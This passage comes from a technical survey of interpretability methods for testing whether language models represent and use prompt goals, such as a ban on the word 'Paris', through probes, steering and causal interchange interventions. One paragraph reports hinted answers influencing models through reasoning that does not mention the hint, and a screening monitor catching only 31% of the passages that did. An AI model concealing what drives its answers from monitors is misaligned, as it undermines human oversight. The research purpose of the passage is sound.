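A constraint can't show an effect if the model would have met it anyway, so signed influence can't exceed the failure rate in the contrast condition. In the experiments on banned concepts, models left the concept out of 90% of outputs when nobody mentioned it, so even a perfectly obeyed ban could have scored only 0.10. In the Taboo experiments, at most 34% of descriptions complied by accident, so a perfectly obeyed instruction could have scored at least 0.66. An experimenter should therefore measure this failure rate first and test the goal in cases where the contrast condition often fails. If there are no such cases, the goal is untested and shouldn't be called inactive.

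An average near zero can also hide opposing effects that cancel out. Among Rana's low-pressure prompts, a small drop in 942 cases offset a large rise in 62. The experimenter should check how the influence varies across prompts as well as its average.

A second cause can hide the first. Suppose the prompt also says to call the city "the City of Light" throughout, and the word "Paris" appears in the following shares of answers:

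| | No ban | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| **No nickname rule** | 60% | 5% |
| **Nickname rule** | 4% | 2% |

In this invented example, deleting the ban from the full prompt changes the rate by two points, so the ban appears inactive. Without the nickname rule, deleting the ban changes the rate by 55 points. The general remedy is to remove the suspected second cause as well and measure the goal's influence again. If the second cause is a habit from training, the comparison requires a model without that habit.

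The text already written can also keep the model's output consistent with a goal. If a prompt ends with "answer in French" and the model has written one French sentence, deleting the instruction changes little, because French text is usually followed by more French text.

### Direct influence and influence through earlier text

A goal in the prompt can affect the next token directly, through the instruction itself, or indirectly, through text that the instruction has already shaped. To separate these effects, the experimenter combines each prompt with each text. The table gives invented probabilities that the next sentence is in French.

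| | Text so far in English | Text so far in French |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the instruction** | 1% | 97% |
| **With the instruction** | 80% | 99% |

The *direct effect* is the change from swapping the prompt while keeping the text fixed. It is 79 points after English text but only 2 after French text. The *text-mediated effect* is the change from swapping the text while keeping the prompt fixed, and it is 96 points without the instruction. The full effect, from 1% to 99%, is 98 points, which equals the text-mediated effect plus the direct effect after French text (96 + 2). Adding 79 to 96 would count the same influence twice, because either the prompt or the text alone produces most of the full effect.

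Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied this method to hints. They gave models multiple-choice questions, with or without a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, x and x′ are the prompts without and with the hint, and c and c′ are the reasoning texts written under them, the two effects are

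direct = E[p(x′, c) − p(x, c)],

text-mediated = E[p(x, c′) − p(x, c)].

In the three small models they tested first, reasoning that didn't mention the hint still raised the probability of the hinted answer on every dataset, even after they removed the hint from the prompt. A hint that gave the answer away in the prompt's formatting code affected the model's answer mostly directly, while one that marked correct answers with black squares acted mostly through the reasoning text. The model they used to screen the reasoning caught only 31% of the passages that did mention a hint, so some of the effect through the text may come from reasoning that mentioned the hint openly.

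To measure the direct effect of the ban on "Paris", an experimenter can take these steps:

1. Have the model write descriptions under the contrast prompt, and cut each one off before "Paris" first appears.
2. Attach each fragment to the prompt with the ban, and then to the contrast prompt.
3. Compare the probability of "Paris" as the next word.
4. Repeat with fragments written under the ban, since the direct effect can depend on the text.

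To measure the text-mediated effect, the experimenter keeps the contrast prompt and changes the fragment. *Thought Branches* (2025) did this for 40 exam questions on which a hint had raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 points. It took reasoning written with the hint, cut it off after a chosen sentence, and attached the fragment to the question without the hint. The model then continued the fragment 100 times. For the ban, the same procedure would show whether an opening such as "A city on the Seine" still keeps the model from writing "Paris" once the instruction is removed.

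The beginning of the reasoning can affect a model's action more than the prompt does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, using 396 pairs of decisions that led to different actions. The action from the decision that supplied the reasoning got an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the action from the decision that supplied the prompt. This held even when only the first tenth of the reasoning was used. But if the reasoning described the situation it came from, the model may simply have treated that description as the more recent account of the facts.

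The direct effect may also fade as the text grows. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) placed the same human-written passage after two different prompts and measured the difference between the model's internal states along the passage. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7. At that rate, the difference shrinks by 32% to 38% each time the text doubles in length. One reason is that the prompt makes up a smaller share of the tokens that attention can draw on.

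*Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) measured how the probabilities of the words in a fixed poem changed under different prompts, and modelled the change as a·e^(−bx) + c, where x is the token's position. The constant c represents influence that never fades, whereas Xiang's curve falls towards zero. This difference hardly matters for a 30-word description, but it would for a long conversation.

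Neither curve is enough to tell how long a ban lasts. Xiang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the prompts were mostly ordinary sentences with no instruction about the text that came next. Attention heads that look up a rule when it applies might make its effect last longer. Both studies also averaged over many tokens, which could hide an effect at the one token where "Paris" was likely.

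### Comparing single answers

To test whether the ban changed one particular answer, the model has to be run with and without the ban using the same random draws for sampling. If the draws differ, the two answers might differ for that reason alone. Signed influence can't settle the question because it is an average over many answers.

The Gumbel-max method separates the model's probabilities from the luck. At each step, every token v gets a random number u(v), and the model writes the token with the highest total

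log p(v) + u(v).

If each u(v) is −log(−log r), with r drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this selects each token with exactly its probability. The experimenter can then change the prompt and reuse the same random numbers.

Suppose an answer can begin only with "Paris" or "A", and "Paris" has a probability of 90% without the ban and 30% with it. Each word's total is the natural log of its probability plus a random number, and the answer begins with the word that has the higher total. If the random numbers are 0.2 for "Paris" and 0.5 for "A", the totals without the ban are 0.09 and −1.80, so the answer begins with "Paris". With the ban they are −1.00 and 0.14, so it begins with "A". If the random numbers are 2.0 and 0.1, the answer begins with "Paris" with or without the ban. Over many draws, this happens in 30% of cases, and the ban changes the opening from "Paris" to "A" in 60%. So the ban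 would change the opening of two in three answers that begin with "Paris" without it.

An experimenter who has only the finished text can work backwards. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, do this at each token of the original text as follows:

1. Draw a total for the token that the model actually wrote, from the standard Gumbel distribution.
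2. Draw a total for every other token, centred on its own log probability and limited to values below the winner's.
3. Subtract each token's log probability from its total, which leaves its random number.
4. Generate the new answer with these numbers, and draw fresh ones if it runs past the end of the original.

Many sets of random numbers could have produced the same text, so the experimenter has to repeat the procedure and report how often each outcome occurs.

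Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to study changes to the model itself. In one test, they edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then generated counterparts of 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. Only 54.6% of the counterparts placed it in Rome, and the rest still placed it in Paris. Unrelated details also changed, including the name of the museum's founder. Counterparts of random Wikipedia sentences, unrelated to the edit, still differed from the originals by 10–15%. A single different token changes the context for every token after it, so small differences build up.

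In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) changed the prompt, as a test of the ban would. Their model configured a mobile network from a user's request, and they asked what would have happened under a different request. When they reused the sampling noise and an estimate of the network's random conditions, the average error for data speed was 0.15, compared with 0.28 when they ran the system again. But they defined the correct answer as the result of a rerun with the same random seed, which favored a method that keeps the randomness fixed.

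The method assumes a particular rule for using random numbers to choose tokens. Another rule could leave every token's probability unchanged but pair the answers differently, and as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge, no amount of output would reveal which pairing is right. If the software used Gumbel noise and saved it, the comparison is exact for that system. Otherwise, it shows what follows from one reasonable assumption about sampling. Greedy decoding uses no randomness, so the experimenter can compare the two answers directly.

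Reusing the same random numbers doesn't preserve the meaning of a choice. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a player in a text game who meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In another scene, the player meets a lion and option 2 is to face it. The token method makes "2" more likely in the second scene because the player chose "2" in the first, even though hiding was cautious and facing the lion is reckless.

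Their alternative compares answers on a chosen feature of their meaning, such as caution. The feature's value in the original answer is used to estimate the random factors behind it, and then which values are likely in the new situation. The method favours answers with those values. It requires only samples from the model, but many of them.

They tested the new method on short biographies after an intervention that shifted GPT2-XL from writing about men to writing about women. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with the new method and 40% with the token method. The new method uses the original profession to choose the new text, which nearly guarantees a good score on this measure. The experiment still shows how often the token method changes a feature that a reader would expect to stay the same.

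The choice of feature can hide a goal's effect. Suppose the goal is a ban on naming the city in a description of Paris. If the feature is whether the description names the city, the method makes the new answer more likely to match the original on that feature, and so understates the ban's effect. A safer feature is one that the ban doesn't restrict, such as whether the description is about history or landmarks. The experimenter can then compare two descriptions of the same kind and see whether only one says "Paris".

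## Testing for an internal representation that lasts and is used

The second criterion requires an internal representation that lasts and that the model uses. Testing for one takes a probe and then an intervention. A drop in the probability of "Paris" isn't enough evidence, because the model could produce the drop at one token and represent nothing about the ban at the next.

### How to run the test

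For the ban on "Paris", the test has six steps.

1. Write several hundred pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair bans a word, and the other mentions the same word harmlessly, as "for readers living outside Paris" does.
2. Follow both prompts with the same description, one that avoids the word, and record the residual stream at each of its tokens. If the descriptions differed, the probe could tell the prompts apart from the answers alone.
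3. Train a probe at one position, such as the fifth token, to tell which kind of prompt came before.
4. Apply the same probe at later positions, on pairs that were not in its training data, and plot its accuracy against position. This plot is a *persistence curve*.
5. Remove the probe's direction from the activations and let the model write. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is h − (h · w)w. If the ban works through this direction, "Paris" should become more likely.
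6. Add the direction in runs without the ban, where "Paris" should become less likely. Repeat both interventions with random directions of the same size, since a large enough change in any direction can damage the text.

The curve can fall while the information is still present, because the model may encode the ban differently at the twentieth token than at the fifth. A new probe trained at the twentieth token would show whether it is still there. Removal can also fail to reveal that the model uses a representation. "Paris" stays unlikely after the edit if the activations contain a second copy of the ban or a later layer retrieves it from the prompt again.

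The probe has to read the residual stream at the answer's own tokens, because the stored prompt trivially retains the information. A probe trained on the key-value cache could detect the ban as easily at the last token as at the first, and it could do the same for any other phrase in the prompt.

### Carried, re-read and recovered goals

A goal can reach a late token in several ways. A *carried* goal is present in the activations at each token of the answer, and later tokens get it from those activations. A *re-read* goal stays in the prompt until an attention head retrieves it from the instruction's keys and values at a token where it is relevant. A *recovered* goal comes from the text written so far, as when the model keeps writing in French because its earlier sentences are in French.

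The route affects what a persistence curve can show. If a model rereads the ban only where "Paris" is a likely next word, the curve would stay near chance for most of the answer and rise at those few tokens, even if the model obeyed the ban perfectly. Sen Sharma and colleagues proposed that models reread their goals in this way. A definition that requires a trace at every token would exclude such a goal.

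To separate the routes, an experimenter can block attention. From a chosen token onwards, the software sets every attention score for the instruction's tokens to minus infinity, so that their weights become zero. The model can still attend to the rest of the prompt and to the answer so far. In a second run, the experimenter gives the model the same partial answer after the contrast prompt and recomputes all the activations. The two runs should affect the ban's influence on the next token as follows:

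| How the goal reaches the token | Attention to the instruction blocked | Same text after the contrast prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Re-read from the prompt** | The influence disappears. | The influence disappears. |
| **Carried by the answer's activations** | The influence remains. | The influence disappears. |
| **Recovered from the text** | The influence remains. | The influence remains. |

The experimenter should repeat the test with the prompt's last few tokens blocked as well. These tokens come after the instruction, so the model may have copied the ban into their activations, where it could still affect later tokens even when the instruction itself is blocked. Blocking an unrelated phrase of the same length shows how much damage the procedure does by itself.

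A model can get different parts of a goal from different places. To follow the 30-word limit, it has to get the number 30 from the prompt or from a copy of it, but it can get the number of words so far only from the answer.

In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim (2026) strengthened the instruction's influence on attention by multiplying the stored keys of its tokens by a factor greater than 1 while the model wrote. This raises positive attention scores and makes negative ones more negative, so heads that already matched the instruction tend to attend to it more. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, accuracy per prompt rose from 73.5% to 78.8%. The result suggests that attending to the instruction while generating the answer can help models follow it, but it doesn't show how much of their normal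 compliance depends on that attention.

Their method acts only where the model has a plausible alternative. It accepts the changed prediction only if the new top token originally had at least a fraction β of the old top token's probability. If β were 0.2 and "Paris" had a probability of 90%, a replacement would need at least 18%. All other tokens together would have only 10%, so "Paris" would remain the top token.

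Making a model attend more to one goal can make it worse at another. An older method, PASTA, makes selected attention heads attend less to everything except the instruction. Kang and Kim tested it on maths problems that required a particular answer format. Correct formatting rose from 79.2% to 99.2%, but correct answers fell from 82.7% to 48.1%. A plausible reason is that the heads attended too little to the problem itself.

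### What a probe's accuracy has to beat

A probe can score well by detecting something that merely accompanies the goal. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) gives an example. Agarwal trained the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The recipe prompts didn't mention the ban, so the constraint had to come from the model's weights.

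One version of the model learned by imitating recipes in which a program had replaced the banned ingredients. Another learned by reinforcement, with a reward equal to the share of the five ingredients that a recipe left out. Both learned to comply, but they lost other abilities:

| | Before training | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes for which the model leaves out all five when asked what it would use | 4% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
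| Dishes for which it names at least one when asked what a chef would use | 93% | 35.7% | 13.7% |
| Banned ingredients it lists as ones it avoids, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The question about the chef helps identify what the models learned. A model that only avoids cooking with garlic can still say that chefs use it. These models largely stopped naming the ingredients in either case, so their constraint was closer to "don't write these words" than to "don't cook with these things".

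Agarwal tried to teach the distinction with a second reward for leaving the banned ingredients out of the model's own choices and including them in a chef's. The resulting model included them almost everywhere, leaving them out of its own choices for only 3% of dishes and naming one for the chef in 91%. Throughout training, one part of the reward tended to fall as the other rose, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84 in the two runs. One part discouraged the same words that the other encouraged, and the model didn't learn to make its choice depend on who was cooking.

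He then looked for the constraint in the activations by training probes at the last token of the prompt, before the recipe began, to predict which of the five ingredients the recipe would leave out. He trained them on 900 dishes and tested them on another 100. The best probe, a small two-layer network using activations from layer 24, was right 83.8% of the time.

The recipes left out heavy cream 94% of the time and garlic only 19%, so a predictor can do well by ignoring the dish and giving each ingredient's usual outcome. It is right for 81% of dishes on garlic, 73% on butter, 94% on heavy cream, 72% on soy sauce and 67% on sugar, an average of 77.4%. The probe gained only 6.4 points over this from information about the particular dish. Its gain looks larger against a predictor that always gives the more common outcome across all ingredients, which is right 65.0% of the time, because that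 predictor ignores the differences between ingredients.

Even those points may have nothing to do with the constraint. They came almost entirely from soy sauce and sugar, the ingredients whose use varies most between cuisines. A recipe for Scandinavian salmon leaves out soy sauce whether or not it is banned, so a probe could gain accuracy by recognising the cuisine. Agarwal proposes repeating the test in a setting where a program can decide whether the constraint applies, such as code that might or might not call for an outdated library function.

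It is also unclear which model the probe was applied to. A model that leaves out all five ingredients in about 90% of dishes must leave out garlic, one of the five, at least that often, yet the probed model left it out of only 19%. That figure is consistent with the untrained model or the one trained with the reward that failed. If the probe was applied to one of those, its accuracy is not evidence about the constraint that the successful training produced.

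When asked which ingredients it would use, the model predicted the contents of its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, higher than the probe's. The probe therefore missed information that the model could use in an answer, although knowledge of cuisines could explain both scores. Agarwal concludes that models can act on a constraint and answer direct questions about their choices, yet fail to list what they avoid. This conclusion depends on the self-reporting model having learned the constraint, which the garlic figure puts in doubt.

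The paired prompts for the ban on "Paris" avoid the problem with base rates, because half the prompts for each subject contain the ban, so guessing is right 50% of the time. They still need a control with unrelated labels, such as a second probe of the same kind trained to tell "for readers living outside Paris" from "for readers travelling outside Paris". If this probe is as accurate throughout the answer as the probe for the ban, both curves may show only that the activations retain details of the prompt. A third control is to test the probe for the ban on new wording. If it was trained on "without using the word Paris", it should also detect "leave out the city's name"; otherwise it may have learned to recognise a phrase.

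### Following a goal through an answer

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) measured a probe at several points in an answer in *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, one of the earlier studies to do so. They combined 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé, with five types of instruction, including bans on certain words. Their probes predicted whether the model would follow the instruction. The table gives the results on new tasks as AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5.

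| | End of prompt | Middle of answer | End of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaMA-2-7B** | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| **LLaMA-2-13B** | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| **Phi-3-mini** | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

The signal nearly disappears in the middle of the answer and returns at the end. Heo and colleagues suggest that the activations in the middle mostly concern the next token. By the end, the answer itself reveals much about whether the model complied, so the signal's return doesn't show that the model kept representing the goal throughout. For example, one of the five instructions was to finish with a given sentence, and the final tokens show whether the model did.

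The probes failed on types of instruction not in their training data, scoring between 0.50 and 0.56 at the end of the prompt. When the new type was a ban on words, the scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.56 across models and layers. Training on 25 types of instruction instead of five didn't fix this, so the study found no general signal of compliance.

The probes' success on new tasks may partly reflect base rates. If models follow some types of instruction more often than others, a probe trained on all the types together can do well by recognising the type. Phi-3 followed one type every time, and its probe had the highest score. This would also explain why the probes failed on new types.

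A predictor of success differs from a detector of the goal because the predictor should give a low score to a ban that is active but fails.

Measuring a single token can also be unreliable. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) ran probes at every token of seven models' written reasoning to look for signs of a harmful answer or a mathematical error. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single-token scores changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. Probes that pooled information over the tokens predicted harmful answers with an average AUROC of 92.5%, compared with 72.0% for probes that used only the last token. Measuring several neighbouring tokens together might change the weak result that Heo and colleagues found in the middle of answers.

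The pooling method isn't suitable for a persistence curve, however. It keeps the largest value so far in each dimension of the probe's internal vector, so the score at token 25 may depend on something that appeared only at token 2. To test whether the ban is still present, an experimenter could average the scores over short, separate windows of about five tokens.

These probes can also fail on new data. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a probe for harmful answers on one dataset and tested it on another, its AUROC for one Gemma model was 30.7%, well below chance.

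Persistence matters more in long conversations, where models may drift away from an instruction. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Li and colleagues, from the same year, that models tend to deviate from instructions as they generate more text. Compliance may fall because the model has lost its representation of the goal, because it has stopped using a representation that is still there, or because the conversation pushes more strongly toward the forbidden output. Measuring compliance alone can't distinguish between these causes.

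An experimenter can tell these causes apart by measuring the probe's accuracy, the instruction's direct effect and how often the model complies at each turn. If the model breaks the ban more often while the probe remains accurate and the direct effect shrinks, the representation has probably lost its influence. If the direct effect stays the same, a stronger pull towards "Paris" is the more likely cause.

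### Holding a word in mind while writing something else

Having a model copy a given sentence can help to separate its internal representations from the text it writes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told several Claude models to copy a sentence and either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not to think about it. At each token of the sentence, he measured how closely the activations aligned with a direction for that word, and compared this with the alignment for other unrelated words.

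All the models represented the word above the baseline when told to think about it, and less strongly when told not to. Both prompts named the word, so naming it can't explain the difference. Offering a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to a direct instruction. When Lindsey put the word in a remark such as "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums", the positive and negative versions differed much less or not at all.

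In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation rose sharply at some tokens and fell at others, with no obvious pattern. By the last layer it had returned to baseline, whereas in the older Claude 3 models it stayed above baseline. Lindsey suggests that the representation pushed the older models toward saying the word, while the newer model kept the representation from affecting its output.

These measurements show that an instruction can put a concept in the activations while the model writes about something else. They don't show that the concept has any effect, because Lindsey didn't remove it, and the instruction required only that the output copy the sentence.

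When told not to think about a word, most models still represented it more strongly than the baseline. A model told not to write "Paris" might also still represent the city strongly. A probe for the concept of Paris could then give the same result whether the model is avoiding the word or about to write it, so the test needs a probe that detects that the word is forbidden.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran a related experiment with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each word that is a single token, the lens finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say the word now or later. It uses the average effect of small changes at layer l on the final layer:

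J(l) = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)], with t′ ≥ t.

Here t is the position of the change, t′ is the same or a later position, and the average covers positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J(l) and converting the result into word scores ranks words by how strongly the activation inclines the model to say them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the top word in several layers was "orange", while the last layers pointed to the rest of "crookedly". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, "nine" appeared in some layers and "seven" in later ones.

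A control weakens the case for treating such readings as signs of a goal. For arithmetic and for categories such as fruit, just mentioning the target in the prompt brought it to the top of the list almost as often as telling the model to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the target had about the same effect as mentioning it. Describing the target as irrelevant brought it to the top much less often.

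The measure may understate the effect of instructions, because the target counted as present if it ranked first at any layer and any position. A model that kept the target active throughout the sentence therefore scored the same as one that represented it once. A persistence curve would distinguish the two.

### Adding and removing the representation

A probe shows that information can be read from the activations, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it. Heo and colleagues added their probe's direction to the last-layer activations at the end of the prompt. The share of instructions the models followed rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, for example from 57% to 59% for the smaller LLaMA model and from 58% to 64% for Mistral. Adding random directions lowered that share by 2 to 8 points.

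The gain is small, and the main results came from a direction fitted on the full dataset, including the test prompts. With separate training and test sets, the results were similar but slightly worse. The location of the edit also limits what the experiment shows. If the researchers changed only the final layer at the end of the prompt, they could directly affect only the first token of the answer, and any later improvements would have to follow from that token.

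It is also unclear what the direction represents. Heo and colleagues used 20 prompts that banned keywords to compare the direction with the activation changes caused by rewording the prompt, giving an easier instruction or choosing a different task. The direction aligned most closely with the change caused by rewording. The edit may therefore have worked like a better phrasing of the request, without strengthening a representation of the ban.

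Stolfo and colleagues built steering vectors from pairs of prompts with and without an instruction. They took the difference between the activations at the last token of the two prompts and averaged it over many requests. If u is this average difference, scaled to length 1, they changed each activation h at one layer to

h′ = h + (z − h · u)u,

where z is the average value of h · u when the instruction is present. This gives every token the amount of the direction that the instruction normally produces at the end of a prompt. For some instructions they adjusted the strength by hand.

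The researchers tested four models with at most 9 billion parameters. When the prompt didn't state the format requirement, the models met it by accident in about 10% of cases, and steering raised this to about 30%. When the prompt did state it, steering clearly helped two of the four models. So the vectors contain something that can produce the required behaviour. But the researchers added them at every token of the answer, so their effect doesn't show that a model would keep such a representation active by itself.

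A vector can also represent something broader than the instruction. A vector built from requests to be brief shortened one description of a film plot from 324 words to 81, and to 23 at double the strength. The 23-word version would meet a 30-word limit, even though the vector contained no particular word limit and only pushed towards brevity.

Vectors derived from instructions that banned a word, such as "ensure the word does not appear", made that word more likely. Each vector came from comparing a prompt that named the word with one that didn't, so it probably captured the mention along with the ban. Stolfo and colleagues solved the problem by subtracting a vector built from requests to include the word. An experimenter who wants a vector for the ban itself should use a contrast prompt that also mentions "Paris".

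They also steered the small Phi-3 model towards two constraints at once, adding each vector at its own layer. Steering for format and length improved compliance with both, as did steering for lower-case text and avoiding a given word. Because the experimenters supplied these representations, the results don't show whether a model represents both constraints when it reads them in a prompt.

Adding a vector shows that the vector is enough to cause a change. To test whether the model uses a representation it formed itself, experimenters have to remove or replace that representation. Gurnee and colleagues did this with passages in various languages. For a Spanish passage, they replaced the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" over the tokens of a question about the passage. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous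 author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks. A persistence curve could therefore have been the same for every task, even though the model used this representation to answer questions and didn't need it to continue the text. The results were similar across eight passages. For a ban on "Paris", the removal test has to measure whether the model still avoids the word when it writes a description. A changed answer to "Which word must you avoid?" would show only that the model uses the representation to report the rule.

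The effect of removing a concept also depends on the layer. Gurnee and colleagues report that suppressing the mention of a concept depends on the lens directions in earlier layers, while naming it depends on those in late layers. Removing "Paris" from the activations in an earlier layer might therefore make the model more likely to write the word, by stopping it from recognising what it has to avoid, while removing it in a late layer might simply stop the model from writing it.

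A model can also meet a constraint without a representation that the chosen tool can detect. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude continue passages with lines of roughly equal length. Claude broke its lines at about the right place, but no character counts appeared in the lens. Replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When they asked Claude for the length of a line, the counts appeared, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65.

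The model must have had some information about line length in both cases, because it used that information to place the line breaks. The lens is meant to find representations that the model could put into words, and the model evidently used another kind to place the breaks. A model might keep to a 30-word limit in the same way, so the limit could be active even if the lens finds no "thirty" or running word count.

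## Testing whether the model's internals match a causal model of the goals

A probe and an edit to the activations can show that a model uses information about the ban on "Paris", but they reveal little about how the model uses it or combines it with the 30-word limit. The third criterion, correspondence with a causal model, is stricter. A causal model is a small diagram of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. An experimenter changes one variable in the diagram, predicts the effect on the output, makes the matching change inside the network, and compares the network's output with the prediction.

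### Swapping a single instruction

The simplest causal model has one variable, the instruction, which determines the answer. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, tested such a causal model on three open Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their prompts came in pairs that differed only in a keyword. In one pair, both prompts listed "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", but one asked for the value of "glyph" and the other for the value of "fruit". Other pairs asked which of two people wanted to go to a certain place, or asked for the first or last letter of a word.

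They ran both prompts and copied the residual stream at the keyword from one run into the other, one layer at a time. The *flip rate* at a layer is the share of prompts whose answer switches to that of the other prompt:

flip rate = (answers that switch) / (prompts patched).

The flip rate was high in the early layers and then fell to nearly zero. Fitting a two-level step to each flip-rate curve located the fall, and the last layer before the step is called the *onset*. The onset varied between tasks and models, but it came at about the same depth when two tasks were chained, such as looking up a value and giving its first letter.

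Pola and Balasubramanian interpret the onset as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and starts carrying it out. The evidence supports the narrower claim that later positions have by then collected what they need from the keyword, so changing the keyword's own activations no longer affects the answer. The results of patching the prompt's last token fit this claim. In the largest model, these patches did almost nothing before the onset and flipped some answers afterwards, though never as many as the early keyword patches did. So the information had moved, but the experiment doesn't show what the model had done with it. The high flip rate in the first layers is also uninformative by itself, because a swap before the first layer is equivalent to typing the other keyword and succeeds whenever the model answers both prompts correctly.

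As a control, the researchers patched a stretch of the content as long as the keyword, and no answer flipped at any layer. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the content comes before the keyword in all their example prompts. Each position in a Llama model can draw only on earlier tokens, so the content's activations are the same in both runs and the patch changed nothing. Damaging the keyword's activations might be enough to make a model pick the only other candidate in the prompt. A stricter control would test this by inserting activations from an unrelated prompt at the keyword and counting how often the answer still switches to the expected one.

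### A causal model with two constraints

The running case needs separate variables for its two constraints:

- W, the forbidden word
- L, the word limit
- C, the number of words used so far
- R, the ranking of possible next words that the model would have without either constraint

One rule combines them. If C has reached L, the answer ends. Otherwise, the next word is the highest-ranked word in R that isn't W. The rule is crude, because a competent writer plans a sentence to finish before the limit instead of breaking off at it. But it makes definite predictions that an experiment could disprove.

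An *interchange intervention* uses a base run and a source run. In the causal model, the experimenter sets one variable in the base run to its value in the source run and computes the new output. In the network, the experimenter replaces the base run's activations that are supposed to play that variable's role with those from the source run. The experimenter then checks whether the two outputs agree.

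Suppose the base prompt sets a limit of 30 words and bans "Paris", and the answer so far is "It lies on the Seine and is known for the Eiffel Tower.", which is 12 words. Suppose also that R ranks "Paris" first and "Visitors" second, so the next word in the base run is "Visitors". The network outputs in this table are invented.

| Variable exchanged | Source run | Values after the swap | Predicted output | Possible network output |
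|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden word | Same text, "Louvre" banned, limit of 12 | W = "Louvre", L = 30, C = 12 | "Paris" | "Paris" |
| Word limit | Same text, "Louvre" banned, limit of 12 | W = "Paris", L = 12, C = 12 | End of answer | "Visitors" |
| Word limit | Same text, "Louvre" banned, limit of 20 | W = "Paris", L = 20, C = 12 | "Visitors" | "Paris" |
| Words used | Same prompt, 30 words written | W = "Paris", L = 30, C = 30 | End of answer | End of answer |

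If the network keeps writing past the limit after a patch meant to change it to 12, the patch may not have changed the network's representation of the limit, or the network may be using another copy of it. If the network writes "Paris" after a patch meant only to change the limit from 30 to 20, the patch has also changed the ban, so the chosen activations don't separate the two constraints.

The source run must differ from the base run in both constraints to reveal this second fault. If it differed only in the limit, replacing the network's entire state would always produce the output the causal model predicts.

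*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps in which the network and the causal model give the same output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use it as a graded version of a strict definition. The causal model A is an exact abstraction of the network N if, for every input x and every intervention i,

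τ(Nᵢ(x)) = A_τ(i)(τ(x)),

where τ translates the network's states, inputs and interventions into the terms of the causal model. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and intervening on the causal model. Large networks rarely meet this standard, so researchers usually report the IIA.

### What a score of 85% is worth

Suppose 170 of 200 randomly chosen swaps match, for an IIA of 85%. Another 200 swaps would give a slightly different figure. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the score as an estimate of an average over a stated population of inputs and swaps, and gives formulas for its uncertainty. If the experimenter fixes the number of swaps n in advance, then with probability 1 − δ the estimate is off by at most

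√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

With 200 swaps and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.096. Each swap either matches or doesn't, so the experimenter can also use the exact binomial interval, which is narrower. Other ways of getting the same 170 matches give wider intervals.

| How the experimenter got 170 matches in 200 swaps | 95% interval for the IIA |
|---|---|
| Fixed 200 swaps in advance, exact binomial interval | 79% to 90% |
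| Fixed 200 swaps in advance, formula above | 75% to 95% |
| Tested 28 layers with 200 swaps each and reported the best | 72% to 98% |
| Checked the score after every swap and stopped at 200 | 66% to 100% |

When an experimenter reports the best of 28 layers, the calculation divides δ by 28. For repeated checking, it replaces δ at each step with the much smaller 6δ/(π²n²), which keeps the chance of ever being wrong below 5%. By the formula above, getting within 5 points takes 738 swaps, and getting within 2 points takes 4,612. Asiaee also describes intervals that adapt to how much the scores vary, which in his experiments cut the number of tests needed to confirm a high score by a factor of 10 to 30.

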